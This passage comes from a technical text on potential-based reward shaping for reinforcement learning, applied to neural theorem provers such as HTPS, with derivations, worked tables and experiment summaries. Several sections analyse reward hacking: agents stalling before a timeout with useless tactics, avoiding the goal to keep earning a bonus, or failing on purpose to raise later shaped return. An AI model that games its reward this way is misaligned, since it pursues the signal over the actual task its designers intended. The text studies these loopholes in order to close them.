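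*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure with PPO, the policy-training algorithm introduced earlier. In its cart-pole task, episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and harmful advice penalized the agent by 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents using the 2015 method performed poorly through all 1.2 million training steps, while PPO without shaping reached about 170 to 180 steps per episode. Very slow learning could also produce this result, so it is weaker evidence than the four-cell grid, where the algebra predicts the failure.

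### Adding the potential back

The formula for the shaped value also contains the repair. Since Q_Φ is too low by Φ_t, the agent should choose the action with the largest

Q_Φ(s, a) + Φ_t(s, a).

The two potentials cancel, which restores the original order. Wiewiora and colleagues had prescribed the same rule for fixed potentials in 2003. In the four-cell grid, agents that followed the rule found the best route despite the bad advice.

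The corrected method is safe, but it no longer provides the benefit it was designed for. When the expert gave good advice by rewarding moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues trace this to a time lag. Good advice pushes Φ below zero, because the second table accumulates negated advice. The learned values reflect the potentials of earlier steps, which were closer to zero, while the correction adds the latest and most negative one. Until both tables settle, the sum underrates the actions that the expert recommends.

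### Keeping advice out of the reward

The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and keeps the advice in a separate value function. Behboudian's thesis of the same title gives the simpler form, in which Φ accumulates the advice itself, without the minus sign. The agent then chooses the action with the largest

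Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on Q alone, so under the usual conditions for Sarsa it converges to an optimal policy however bad the advice was.

In the four-cell grid, PIES agents found the best route with the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. The gain was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole. However, the experimenters tuned C separately for each case, and the best value was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose the best value in advance.

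Fading out the extra reward hurts an agent that depends on it to find anything. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. They gave the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and set it to fade out by the middle of training. Scores rose at first, dropped sharply as the extra reward neared zero and did not recover.

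The paper's own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus and adjusts it action by action. It uses two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. If the task critic rates an action below the policy's average in that state, ADOPS lowers the bonus only as much as needed to keep the action below average when both rewards are counted. If the task critic rates the action at or above average, ADOPS raises the bonus only if needed to keep it there. The total return from the bonus may therefore depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping rules out.

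The proof assumes that both critics give exact values and that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to approximate critics by also assuming that the critics' estimates converge with bounded error. In 20 runs per method, ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES. Only a variant that phases in the adjustment, because early critics are unreliable, significantly beat the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038). A prover would face the same difficulty, since ADOPS needs a critic that can already identify which tactics are better than average.

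### Critics that score a tactic

A prover's critic can score a proof state alone or together with a tactic that the prover might apply. The 2012 theorem covers critics that score only the state, even while training changes them, but not critics that also score the tactic, because their score depends on which tactic the prover is about to choose.

After `intro h` in the running example, the prover can finish in two tactics by starting with `obtain`, or in four by starting with `by_contra`. Let γ = 1 and let each tactic have a task reward of −1. A hypothetical critic estimates the return correctly for `obtain` and slightly too low for `by_contra`.

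| Tactic | True return | Critic's score | Shaped value | Score added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `obtain` | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| `by_contra` | −4 | −5 | 1 | −4 |

The shaped value is the true return minus the critic's score. The critic scored `by_contra` at −5, so shaping adds 5 to its value and makes the detour look better than `obtain`. Adding the scores back, as in the last column, restores the right order. If the critic had given the whole state a single score of −2, both values would have risen by 2, to 0 and −2, and `obtain` would have stayed ahead without correction.

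The shaping rewards still cancel over the whole attempt, but the offsetting amount goes to the wrong step. When the prover moves into this state, `intro h` receives the score of whichever tactic comes next, which is −5 before the detour and −2 before the short proof. The penalty for choosing `by_contra` therefore goes to `intro h`, and a learner that compares tactics by the rewards that follow them never counts it against `by_contra`.

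Even with a perfect critic, scores of −2 and −4 would both give shaped values of 0, leaving the prover no basis for choosing the shorter proof.

The correction is also harder to apply in a prover than in a grid. The prover must add the critic's current score to a learned value for each candidate tactic, and a policy network that writes tactics directly, without estimating their returns, has no such values. Retraining the critic also brings back the time lag. If a new critic version raises the score of `by_contra` to −2.5 before the prover has updated its learned value of 1, the sum is −1.5, and the detour again ranks above `obtain`, which is at −2.

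A designer who has only a state–tactic critic can avoid the correction by turning its scores into a potential on states. For example, the designer can score all the candidate tactics when the prover reaches a state and use the highest score as the potential, which gives −2 here. The prover has not yet chosen a tactic at that point, so the 2012 theorem applies, as long as the training code subtracts the same number when the prover leaves the state. Similarly, *PGPO* (2026) derives its training signal for language-model agents from potentials of states and excludes arbitrary bonuses for actions.

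If a prover uses the critic's score for a tactic directly as a bonus, instead of a difference between scores, the bonuses no longer cancel. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such bonuses, including a multiple of a learned action value, change the return by an amount that depends on every action in the attempt, and can therefore change the best policy. In the proof above, a critic that gave each legal tactic a bonus of 1.5 would turn the penalty for a tactic into a net reward of 0.5, so the prover would earn the most by not finishing before its budget ran out.

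## The learner's own value estimate as the potential

A critic that scores only states can serve as a potential even while it changes, and many learners already have such a critic in their value estimate. Ng and his co-authors recommended the optimal values V* as a potential, but nobody knows those until the task is solved. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko et al., 2025) uses the learner's current estimate instead, so the potential improves as the learner does. The method needs no extra network and takes a one-line code change. It also creates a loop, because the learner computes rewards from its own estimates and then trains those estimates on the rewards.

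### The update and its fixed point

Let V(s) be the highest of the learner's current action values in state s. The potential is Φ(s) = ηV(s), where the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. Adding the shaping reward to the usual Q-learning target gives

new Q(s, a) = r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) = r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s).

If the next state is random, V(s′) stands for its average.

Suppose the values have stopped changing. Taking the best action on both sides and moving ηV(s) to the left gives

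(1 + η)V(s) = max_a [r + γ(1 + η)V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation of the original task, with (1 + η)V in the place of V. Its solution is V*, so the learner's estimate settles at

V(s) = V*(s) / (1 + η).

Putting this back into the update gives the action values:

Q(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)] V*(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action is best. The potential converges to ηV*/(1 + η). The paper's theorem gives this limit without the factor η, but the last line of the proof includes it.

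In the three-tactic proof from the running example, with −1 per tactic and γ = 1, the true values of the three states are −3, −2 and −1. With η = 0.5, the learned values are −2, −4/3 and −2/3, and the potentials are half the learned values. Each correct tactic then has a shaped reward of −2/3. A tactic that leaves the state unchanged still has a reward of −1, so its return is exactly 1 lower than the correct tactic's, as it was without shaping.

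For a critic that learns only state values, a rearrangement shows how little the shaping adds. The correction to V(s) after one step is proportional to

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The right-hand side is the correction an unshaped learner would make with its rewards divided by 1 + η and its learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. Shaping therefore gives the critic no new information and only makes its rewards smaller and its steps larger. For action values, Adamczyk and colleagues find an additional term that widens the gaps between actions when η is positive. They also show that no fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates.

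### How large η may be

The fixed point is useful only if the updates reach it. Take two tables of action values whose entries differ by at most d. Their highest values in any state also differ by at most d, so after one update the tables differ by at most

(|η| + γ|1 + η|) d.

If the factor in brackets is below 1, every update brings the tables closer together, and all starting tables converge to the same fixed point. For positive η, the condition is η + γ + γη < 1, or η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For negative η, it reduces to η > −1. Together these give −1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the range stated in the paper.

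The upper limit on η shrinks as the learner looks further ahead, from about 0.11 at γ = 0.8 to about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the usual choice in theorem proving, the limit is 0, so the argument allows no positive η. The argument doesn't cover η = 0 either, since ordinary Q-learning also needs a different convergence argument when γ = 1.

A prover's budget provides such an argument. If the state includes the number of tactics left, no state can occur twice in an attempt, and the values settle backwards from the end of the attempt. Once the values of all next states have settled, the update for state s is V(s) ← c − ηV(s), where c is a constant. Repeating this update converges for any η between −1 and 1. In the last state of the running example, c is −1. With η = 0.5, an estimate that starts at 0 moves through −1, −0.5, −0.75 and −0.625 towards −2/3. With η = 1 it alternates between 0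 and −1 forever, and with η = 2 it diverges.

A smaller learning rate α allows a larger η. Each update multiplies the estimate's distance from the fixed point by 1 − α(1 + η), so the estimate converges as long as α(1 + η) lies between 0 and 2. With α = 0.1, it converges smoothly even when η = 2. These calculations assume a table whose entries are all updated together, and a network that shares parameters between proof states may behave differently.

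### Results in a grid and in Atari games

Adamczyk and colleagues first solved a 7-by-7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. Their method converged fastest when η was about three times the proven maximum, needing roughly 20 per cent fewer rounds of updates than without shaping. They measured computation on a known grid and did not test how quickly an agent would find the goal by exploring.

They then added the method to DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level, and values of η around 2 worked best overall. With the best η chosen separately for each game, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, more than doubled in 5 and fell in 6. Choosing the best of six settings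 after seeing the results favours the method over a baseline with only one setting, particularly with so few runs.

DQN used γ = 0.99, for which the theorem allows η up to 0.005. The smallest value in the Atari experiments was therefore about a hundred times the proven limit. The results show that the method can help a deep network, but they don't test the convergence theorem. In a smaller pendulum swing-up experiment, with 20 runs per setting, positive η also improved results and negative η worsened them.

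### Two ways to train the critic

In bootstrapped shaping, the critic learns from rewards that contain its own scores. Suppose η = 0.5 and the critic's estimate for the last state in the running example is 0.4 too high. The potential is then 0.2 too high, and since the update subtracts it, the new estimate for that state is 0.2 too low. Errors in the next state's score have a larger effect because the update multiplies them by 1 + η, or 1.5. Bahrpeyma describes this feedback loop as a common feature of value-based potentials and finds no general analysis of when it is stable.

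A prover can avoid this loop by training its critic only on whether the kernel accepts the final proof. The target for a proof state is 1 if the attempt ended in an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. Given the same attempts, the critic learns the same scores for any η, but shaping still affects which attempts the prover makes and therefore the critic's training data. If the critic overrates a dead end, the prover goes there more often and fails, and training on those failures lowers the score. An underrated state is harder to correct because the prover avoids it and collects little evidence about it.

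In an older method, *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) took this separation as far as training the value network on recordings of experts before any reinforcement learning began. They assumed that each recording ended at the goal and assigned the target γ^k to a state k steps before the end. The same training method would work on a library of finished proofs. They used differences of the learned values as reward in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and agents learned considerably faster than those given only the sparse reward.

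Their results, from five runs on unseen levels, support using learned values as guidance but don't test policy invariance. Their formula has no task reward, only the difference of values. If the potential were zero at the final state, every policy would have the same return, so the agent can learn the goal only from the value at that state. Expert recordings also contain no failures, whereas a prover's critic has to recognise states from which the prover usually fails.

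When the critic supplying the potential is still being trained, Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential less often or computing it from a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that many methods keep for stability. In Atari games, however, Adamczyk and colleagues got much better scores when they computed the potential from the latest network. Neither source includes a test of this choice in a prover.

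### What the guarantee covers when the critic is part of the learner

In the 2012 proof, the scores cancel along any path, regardless of what produced them. But Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance in the original problem when the potential depends on the learner's internal quantities. The review distinguishes five kinds of dependence, illustrated here with examples from theorem proving.

| The potential depends on | Example in a prover | Where invariance can hold |
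|---|---|---|
| A schedule set in advance | A frozen critic whose weight falls over training | Proof states plus the time |
| A summary sufficient to predict its own changes | A count of past visits to each state | Proof states plus the summary |
| The learner's internals | A critic still in training, or the current policy | Proof states plus the whole learner |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | A score computed from the entire training log | Complete histories |
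| Later information | A newer critic's score on one side of the difference | Nowhere, because the scores don't cancel |

If a schedule lowers the weight during an attempt, the weight has to multiply the potential, not the shaping reward. In the running example, where the three states score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, suppose their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted potentials are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.48, and the resulting shaping rewards sum to −0.2, as they should. Multiplying the original shaping rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8 by the same weights gives a sum of 0.06, and a different path would give a different sum.

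A prover's critic belongs in the third row. Bahrpeyma considers invariance over "proof states plus the whole learner" well defined but of little practical use, because that state space is enormous and keeps changing. Bahrpeyma still puts bootstrapped shaping in the review's strongest class of guarantee, exact preservation of the best policy, but cautions that the label describes the form of the reward, not the behaviour of a deep network trained on it. Looking separately at one attempt and a whole training run shows where this warning applies.

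If the prover copies the critic at the start of an attempt and uses that copy until the attempt ends, the potential is a fixed function of the proof state during that attempt. The 1999 theorem then applies in full, even though the function came from earlier training. Under the conditions of the 2012 theorem, the critic can also change during the attempt, even in response to the prover's own tactics. The original proof states are enough for this claim about a single attempt, and the warning is too broad.

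Over a whole training run the starting offset is no longer beyond the prover's influence. If U_k is the task return of attempt k and Φ_k(s₀) is the critic's score of the theorem when that attempt begins, the shaped returns of K attempts add up to

(U₁ + … + U_K) − (Φ₁(s₀) + … + Φ_K(s₀)).

When a prover fails to prove a theorem, the critic scores that theorem lower afterwards, which raises the shaped return of later attempts. For example, a crude critic could start at 0.5 and then score a theorem by the share of past attempts that succeeded. With a task reward of 1 for a proof, we can compare a prover that succeeds three times with one that fails first and then succeeds twice.

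| Attempt | Always succeeds: score | Shaped return | Fails first: score | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.5 | | 1 |

The second prover finds one fewer proof but collects twice as much shaped return. Bahrpeyma is right in this case, because shaping has changed how behaviours rank over the whole run.

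The strength of this effect depends on how the critic learns. If the critic moves its score a fixed fraction β of the way towards each new outcome, failing instead of succeeding lowers the next score by β, the one after by β(1 − β), and so on. Over any number of later attempts at the same theorem, the learner gains less than 1 in total from these reductions but loses 1 from the failure itself, so failing on purpose never increases its total reward. But a neural critic generalises, so a failure on one theorem can also lower its scores for dozens of similar ones, and the combined gain could then exceed the loss.

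Ordinary training methods don't optimize for this gain, because they treat each attempt as a separate episode and don't credit a tactic with the returns of later attempts. The incentive arises when shaped return is optimized across attempts, such as by training a prover with memory of its previous attempts on their combined return. An engineer who picks the training settings with the highest shaped return would also favour critics that underrate theorems. Comparing settings by the number of theorems proved avoids this.

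The designer can also remove the offset itself. At the start of each attempt, the training code records the critic's score of the theorem and subtracts it from the potential of every state in that attempt except the end state, whose potential stays at zero. In the running example, the potentials become 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the shaping rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6, which sum to zero. The subtracted number is known before the first tactic, so it doesn't affect the choice between tactics. The shaped return of each attempt then equals its task return, and the prover gains nothing from an earlier failure.

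### Potentials over the whole training history

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a theory of the larger problem, in which the learner is part of the state. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state contains everything the agent has observed since training began. An action in this model can be worthwhile for what the agent learns from it as well as for where it leads. A learning algorithm counts as a policy, and the best one earns the most reward while it learns, averaged over the tasks it may face.

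They prove that potential-based shaping on these enlarged states never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every problem. The potential may depend on the full training history, so it can include a critic trained on it. But the potential's values have to cancel across the entire run, without being reset to zero between attempts.

If the potential carries over from the last state of one attempt to the first state of the next, a failed attempt no longer increases the prover's reward in later attempts, because the offset appears only once, at the start of training. But the score of the last state remains in the total reward for a single attempt, so the prover can again gain by timing out in a highly scored state.

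Lidayan and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, covering bounded potentials that never fall during training. Such a potential must level off, so after some point it can rise by no more than a small amount ε in total. The leftover score can then favour one policy over another by less than ε, and a policy that is best under the shaped reward is within ε of the best under the task reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the shaping rewards it would still have received must be added to its last step.

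This theorem doesn't apply to a critic's score, which is bounded but falls whenever the prover makes a poor move or the critic learns from a failure. It would apply to the share of training theorems that the prover has proved at least once, because that share can't fall. That potential would reward only the first proof of each theorem, so it would give the prover no feedback on unfinished proofs.

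For signals that both rise and fall, Lidayan and colleagues suggest combining a potential that never falls with an ordinary potential on states. The model that computes the ordinary potential can be replaced between training batches, as long as it stays the same within an episode. This agrees with the result for a prover that copies its critic at the start of each attempt.

Two of their experiments show the difference between using a quantity as reward and using it as a potential. In the first, an outer learning system trained an agent to choose between two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which machine was better. The outer system received a count of the agent's pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. When this count was used as a potential, the outer system found a good strategy sooner and still reached the best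 one. Using the count as plain reward instead produced agents that kept pulling that machine even when it was the worse one.

The second experiment used PPO on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the agent receives a reward of −1 per time step. When the agent also received a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential removed that problem but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost the added reward each time the car rolled back. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, which can only rise, the agent reached the goal sooner. A theorem prover could receive the same penalty when a proof needs a temporary step backwards, for example when a tactic splits one subgoal into several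 and the critic's score drops.

### A potential updated by a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 robot experiments resemble a prover whose critic learns only from the kernel, because the labels that train the potential come from a separate vision-language model and contain no shaped reward. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model compares 20 new pairs of images from the robot's attempts, and the potential network trains on the answers. This revises the potential about 250 times in a run of a million steps.

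The labels were often poor. On 10,000 test comparisons per task, accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 per cent across seven tasks, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5 per cent. In the four simpler tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever image that was. On the two tasks with accuracy no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly. On a button-pressing task, the robot learned faster with labels that were 59 per cent accurate than with a hand-designed reward.

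Müller and Kudenko also ran an existing method that adds such a network's score directly to the task reward. It interfered with learning a good policy in three of the five tasks in the main comparison. The shaped agents had no such failures and did better in every task than agents trained on the sparse reward alone. The size of the gains is uncertain because each method had only five runs.

In a further test on a door-opening task, artificial labels of known accuracy replaced the vision-language model, with 20 runs per setting. When most labels were wrong, the agents at first did worse than agents without shaping. Even with every label wrong, they eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading rewards may have made the robot explore more. Clear gains from better labels began at 60 per cent accuracy.

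These results fit the theory well, but they don't settle whether the 2012 guarantee covers the method. Bahrpeyma leaves the claim unverified, because the paper's description doesn't make clear whether relabelling the stored data replaces both scores in each difference or only one. Müller and Kudenko note that frequent changes in reward may slow convergence, and they propose designing agents that allow for them. A prover would have to handle the same changes across thousands of theorems, whereas each robot in these experiments learned a single task.

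## HyperTree Proof Search: a critic that estimates the chance of a proof

The robot's potential came from a separate vision-language model, but a theorem prover can train a critic on its own searches. HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), a system from Meta AI, did this (Lample, Lachaux et al., *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, 2022). The team tested it in three environments: Lean; Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is to substitute expressions for variables; and Equations, a small environment of their own for proving identities and inequalities.

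With 64 attempts per problem, HTPS proved 41 per cent of the MiniF2F test problems in Lean, compared with 36.6 per cent for the earlier prover GPT-f. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 79.9 per cent with half as many attempts. HTPS is still a useful case because its critic estimates the chance of proving a goal, which makes it the most direct candidate for the potential in the running example.

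### The graph and the search

Each node of the HTPS graph is a single goal with its hypotheses, whereas a proof state may list several goals. A tactic connects a goal to the set of subgoals it leaves. For example, if the goal is to prove n + k ≤ m + k from n ≤ m, the tactic `induction k` leaves two subgoals, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1. A tactic that closes its goal leads to the empty set. The graph is called a hypergraph because one connection can lead to several nodes at once. A proof is a hypertree, a part of the graph that starts at the theorem, has no cycles and has an empty set at the end of every branch.

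In Lean, two subgoals may share a metavariable, a blank that a later tactic fills in. Filling it in for one subgoal changes the other, so HTPS keeps these subgoals together and separates only those that don't depend on each other.

The search repeats three steps until it finds a proof or exhausts its budget. The first is selection. At each goal g, starting from the theorem, the search picks a tactic that has done well so far or that the policy considers likely. One of the two rules that Lample and colleagues tried picks the tactic t with the largest

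Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(total visits to g) / (1 + N(g, t)),

leaving aside a correction for searches that run in parallel. Q is the tactic's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, N is the number of times the search has chosen it, and c is a constant. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the average value counts for more.

The search then continues into all the subgoals of the chosen tactic, because a proof needs every one of them. Following a single path, as tree search for board games does, can miss a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove.

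The next step, expansion, begins when selection reaches goals that have no tactics yet. The policy generates several tactics for each goal, and the proof assistant runs them. A goal counts as solved once some tactic leaves no subgoals or only solved ones. It counts as invalid if every generated tactic fails or leads to an invalid goal.

The last step, back-propagation, gives each newly expanded goal a value: 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's score otherwise. The value of a parent is the product of its subgoals' values:

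v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(g_k).

Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that a tactic splits into two goals. The first goal splits again, into a solved goal, which has a value of 1, and one that the critic scores 0.1. The second leads to a single goal that the critic scores 0.4. The theorem's value in this round is (1 × 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.04. The search had tried the same tactic once before, with a value of 0.5, so the tactic's average falls to (0.5 + 0.04)/2 = 0.27.

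Multiplying the values treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. Suppose two subgoals each have a 0.5 chance of being proved, but both depend on the same difficult lemma. A prover that finds the lemma proves both, so the joint chance is close to 0.5, while the product is 0.25. The product can also be too high, since two hard subgoals share one search budget. Wang and colleagues replace the product with the value of the hardest subgoal.

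### What the critic learns

The critic and the policy share one neural network. To score a goal, the network splits probability between two tokens, PROVABLE and UNPROVABLE, and the score is the probability of PROVABLE. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a product of these scores used as a potential is bounded, as the 2012 theorem requires.

HTPS takes the critic's training examples from the finished search graph. The target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For any other goal that the search visited often enough, the target is the average value Q of the tactic that the search ranks highest there. In the example above, the theorem's target would be 0.27.

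A goal gets a target of 0 when all the tactics the policy wrote for it fail, even if the goal is provable. The critic therefore measures what the prover can currently do, and its scores should rise as the policy improves. The provers reload both networks every five minutes, so this critic would be a changing potential.

The targets for unfinished goals also include the critic's own earlier scores, so an error can persist from one round to the next. But the targets include no shaping reward, so using the critic as a potential would not create the loop found in bootstrapped shaping.

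Lample and colleagues tested two alternatives. One had no critic and gave every leaf of a partial proof the value 0.5. The other used hard targets, which set both unfinished and invalid goals to 0. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved, within eight attempts for Metamath and at any time during training for Equations.

| | HTPS critic | No critic | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 68.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
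| Metamath, test | 57.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Equations | 78.1 | 65.6 | 63.1 |

The effect is clearest in Equations, where HTPS proved 125 of 160 identities with its critic, 105 without one and 101 with a critic trained on hard targets. Lample and colleagues conclude that treating every unfinished goal as hopeless is too pessimistic. The simplest way to train a critic, labeling goals only by whether the prover eventually solved them, risks the same pessimism.

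In Metamath, the results for the two kinds of target differ by ten of the 1,000 validation theorems and are identical on the test set. Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each version only once, and an unrelated change, keeping the search settings fixed instead of varying them at random, raised the validation result to 69.8 per cent. The Metamath results therefore support having a critic but provide little evidence about how to train it.

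The version without a critic still had some measure of progress. Every leaf has a value of 0.5, so under the product rule each additional leaf halves the value of a partial proof, and the search prefers partial proofs with fewer leaves. The ablation therefore measures what learned scores add beyond a count of leaves.

A critic may add less when the policy is strong. Wang and colleagues trained a critic to estimate how much work a proof still needs, then set its estimates to zero at test time. Without the estimates, their prover solved 193 of the 244 MiniF2F problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one tactic longer. Zeroing the estimates only at test time is a weaker intervention than the one in HTPS, because the critic had already guided the searches used to train the policy.

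### Where a reward could enter

HTPS trains its policy on proofs it has found, not on rewards. After a successful search, it extracts the smallest proof from the graph, measured by the number of tactics in Metamath and Equations and by computing time in Lean. It then trains the policy to reproduce each tactic in that proof when given the corresponding goal. Failed searches provide training examples only for the critic.

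The choice of proofs to imitate had a larger effect than the critic. On the Metamath validation set, HTPS reached 68.6 per cent when it imitated only the smallest proof of each theorem and 57.4 per cent when it imitated all the proofs it had found. Learning from all frequently visited goals, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, gave 51.6 per cent. In Equations, imitating the smallest proof of every solved goal gave 78.1 per cent, while imitating all proofs of those goals gave 40.6 per cent.

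Training raises the probability of the tactics in the chosen proofs, and the calculation includes no reward to which a shaping term could be added. The same is true of the 2026 prover, which Wang and colleagues train on the tactics of verified proofs. Later in training, they keep at most two proofs per theorem, preferring those with the lowest estimated cost.

Correct shaping would not change which proofs the policy imitates if a designer chose them by shaped return. With a reward of 1 for a proof, every successful attempt at a theorem has the same return, 1 − Φ(s₀). With a reward of −1 per tactic, the shortest proof still has the highest return. If two attempts began under different critic versions, their starting offsets would differ, but by less than 1 for scores between 0 and 1, so the difference could only break ties between proofs of equal length.

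To use the HTPS critic as a potential, the designer would have to train the prover from rewards instead of by imitation, and define what counts as one attempt. The search tries many alternative tactics for the same goal, and the shaping rewards for all of them would not cancel. In the version analysed here, which nobody has published, the prover applies one tactic at a time without going back. Its state is the list of open goals, and each tactic replaces one goal with the subgoals it leaves. The attempt ends when the list is empty, the prover reaches a dead end or the budget runs out.

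### Two potentials from the scores of single goals

The critic scores one goal at a time, so the designer has to combine its scores into a potential for the whole state. Following the product rule, the potential of a state with open goals g₁, …, g_k is

Φ = c(g₁) × c(g₂) × … × c(g_k),

where c is the critic's score. The shaping reward is the change in this product.

Alternatively, the training code can look only at the goal to which the prover applies the tactic. If the tactic replaces the goal g with subgoals g₁, …, g_k, the per-goal reward is

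c(g₁) + c(g₂) + … + c(g_k) − c(g).

To compare the two, we need a state with more than one goal in the running example. After `intro h` and `obtain`, the prover can use `constructor` to split "Q and P" into the goals Q and P, then close them with `exact hq` and `exact hp`. Suppose the critic scores each goal 0.9 and γ = 1. The product is zero at the end, as the terminal condition requires.

| Tactic | Scores of open goals afterwards | Product | Change in product | Per-goal reward |
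|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| `intro h` | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| `obtain` | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| `constructor` | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.01 | +1.0 |
| `exact hq` | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.09 | −0.9 |
| `exact hp` | none | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Sum | | | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both columns sum to −0.2, the negative of the theorem's score. The changes in the product cancel from one state to the next, as for any potential. The per-goal rewards cancel over the tree of goals, because they add each goal's score when a tactic creates the goal and subtract it when the prover applies a tactic to the goal. No tactic creates the theorem, so its score is only subtracted. In a finished proof the prover has applied a tactic to every goal, so only the negative of the theorem's score remains.

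When γ = 1, the per-goal reward is an ordinary potential difference, so the 1999 theorem covers it. Goals that the tactic doesn't change keep their scores, so the reward equals the change in the sum of all open goals' scores.

With γ below 1, this equivalence fails for goals that have to wait. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the per-goal reward discounts the subgoals' scores once, as shaping normally does. Counting steps from zero, `constructor` is step 2, so it adds the score of P with weight 0.9³. The prover closes P at step 4, which subtracts the score with weight 0.9⁴. Since P's score is 0.9, the difference is 0.9 × (0.729 − 0.656), or about 0.07, and a prover could gain such amounts of reward by postponing goals. To restore the cancellation, the training code has to subtract a fraction 1 − γ of every waiting goal's score from the reward at each step.

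Changing the critic while a goal waits can cause a similar mismatch. The per-goal code has to subtract the score it added when the tactic created the goal, so it needs to record that score.

### Which of the two guides better

Invariance holds for both potentials, but a prover that is still learning would respond to them differently. The per-goal reward for `constructor` is 1.0, as much as the task reward for a whole proof, although the tactic has only divided the work. A tactic that splits one goal with score 0.8 into ten with score 0.9 would immediately earn 8.2. The corresponding penalties come only as the prover closes the ten goals, so early in training the prover would tend to split goals whenever it could.

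The product avoids this because it accounts for the need to prove every goal. However, it treats the goals as independent, which can make it penalize a good tactic. If a goal with score 0.5 splits into two goals with score 0.5 that depend on the same lemma, the potential falls to 0.25, and the prover recovers the loss only when it closes one of them. The product also becomes very small when many goals are open. With ten goals at 0.5, it is about 0.001, and closing one of them raises it by only another 0.001. A false independence assumption can make the guidance poor, but it cannot break policy invariance, since any function of the state may serve as the potential.

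Using the sum of the logarithms of the open goals' scores as the potential combines the advantages of both. This sum equals the logarithm of the product. The training code can still compute it goal by goal, and each additional open goal lowers it. In the example, `constructor` earns about 0.01 and each `exact` about 0.11. The logarithm of a score near 0 is a very large negative number, so the designer would need to set a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.01, no single goal can contribute less than −4.6.

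### Finished proofs and timeouts

By default, none of these potentials is zero at every ending. The table compares the product with the sum of scores on which the per-goal reward is based.

| Ending | Product | Sum of scores | Required value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished proof | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead end with one invalid goal | 0 | Scores of the other open goals | 0 |
| Timeout | Product of the open goals' scores | Sum of the open goals' scores | 0 |

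A finished proof has no open goals, so the product version of the potential ends at 1 and the sum version at 0, by the usual conventions for empty products and sums. As with Kim and Yun's idealised potential, the leftover 1 in the product version harmlessly doubles a binary task reward when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the leftover term adds γ times the discounted task reward, which multiplies the reward for every proof by 1 + γ, whatever its length.

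A timeout is different because the leftover depends on where the attempt stopped. The policy described earlier, which stalls at a score of 0.8 and keeps 0.6 in shaping reward, is easy to build in Lean. After `intro h` and `obtain`, the prover uses the rest of its budget on tactics such as `have h2 : True := trivial`. Each one adds a useless hypothesis and leaves the goal unchanged, so the critic may well keep its score at 0.8. HTPS discards tactics that create a cycle in its graph, but these don't, because each added hypothesis produces a new state.

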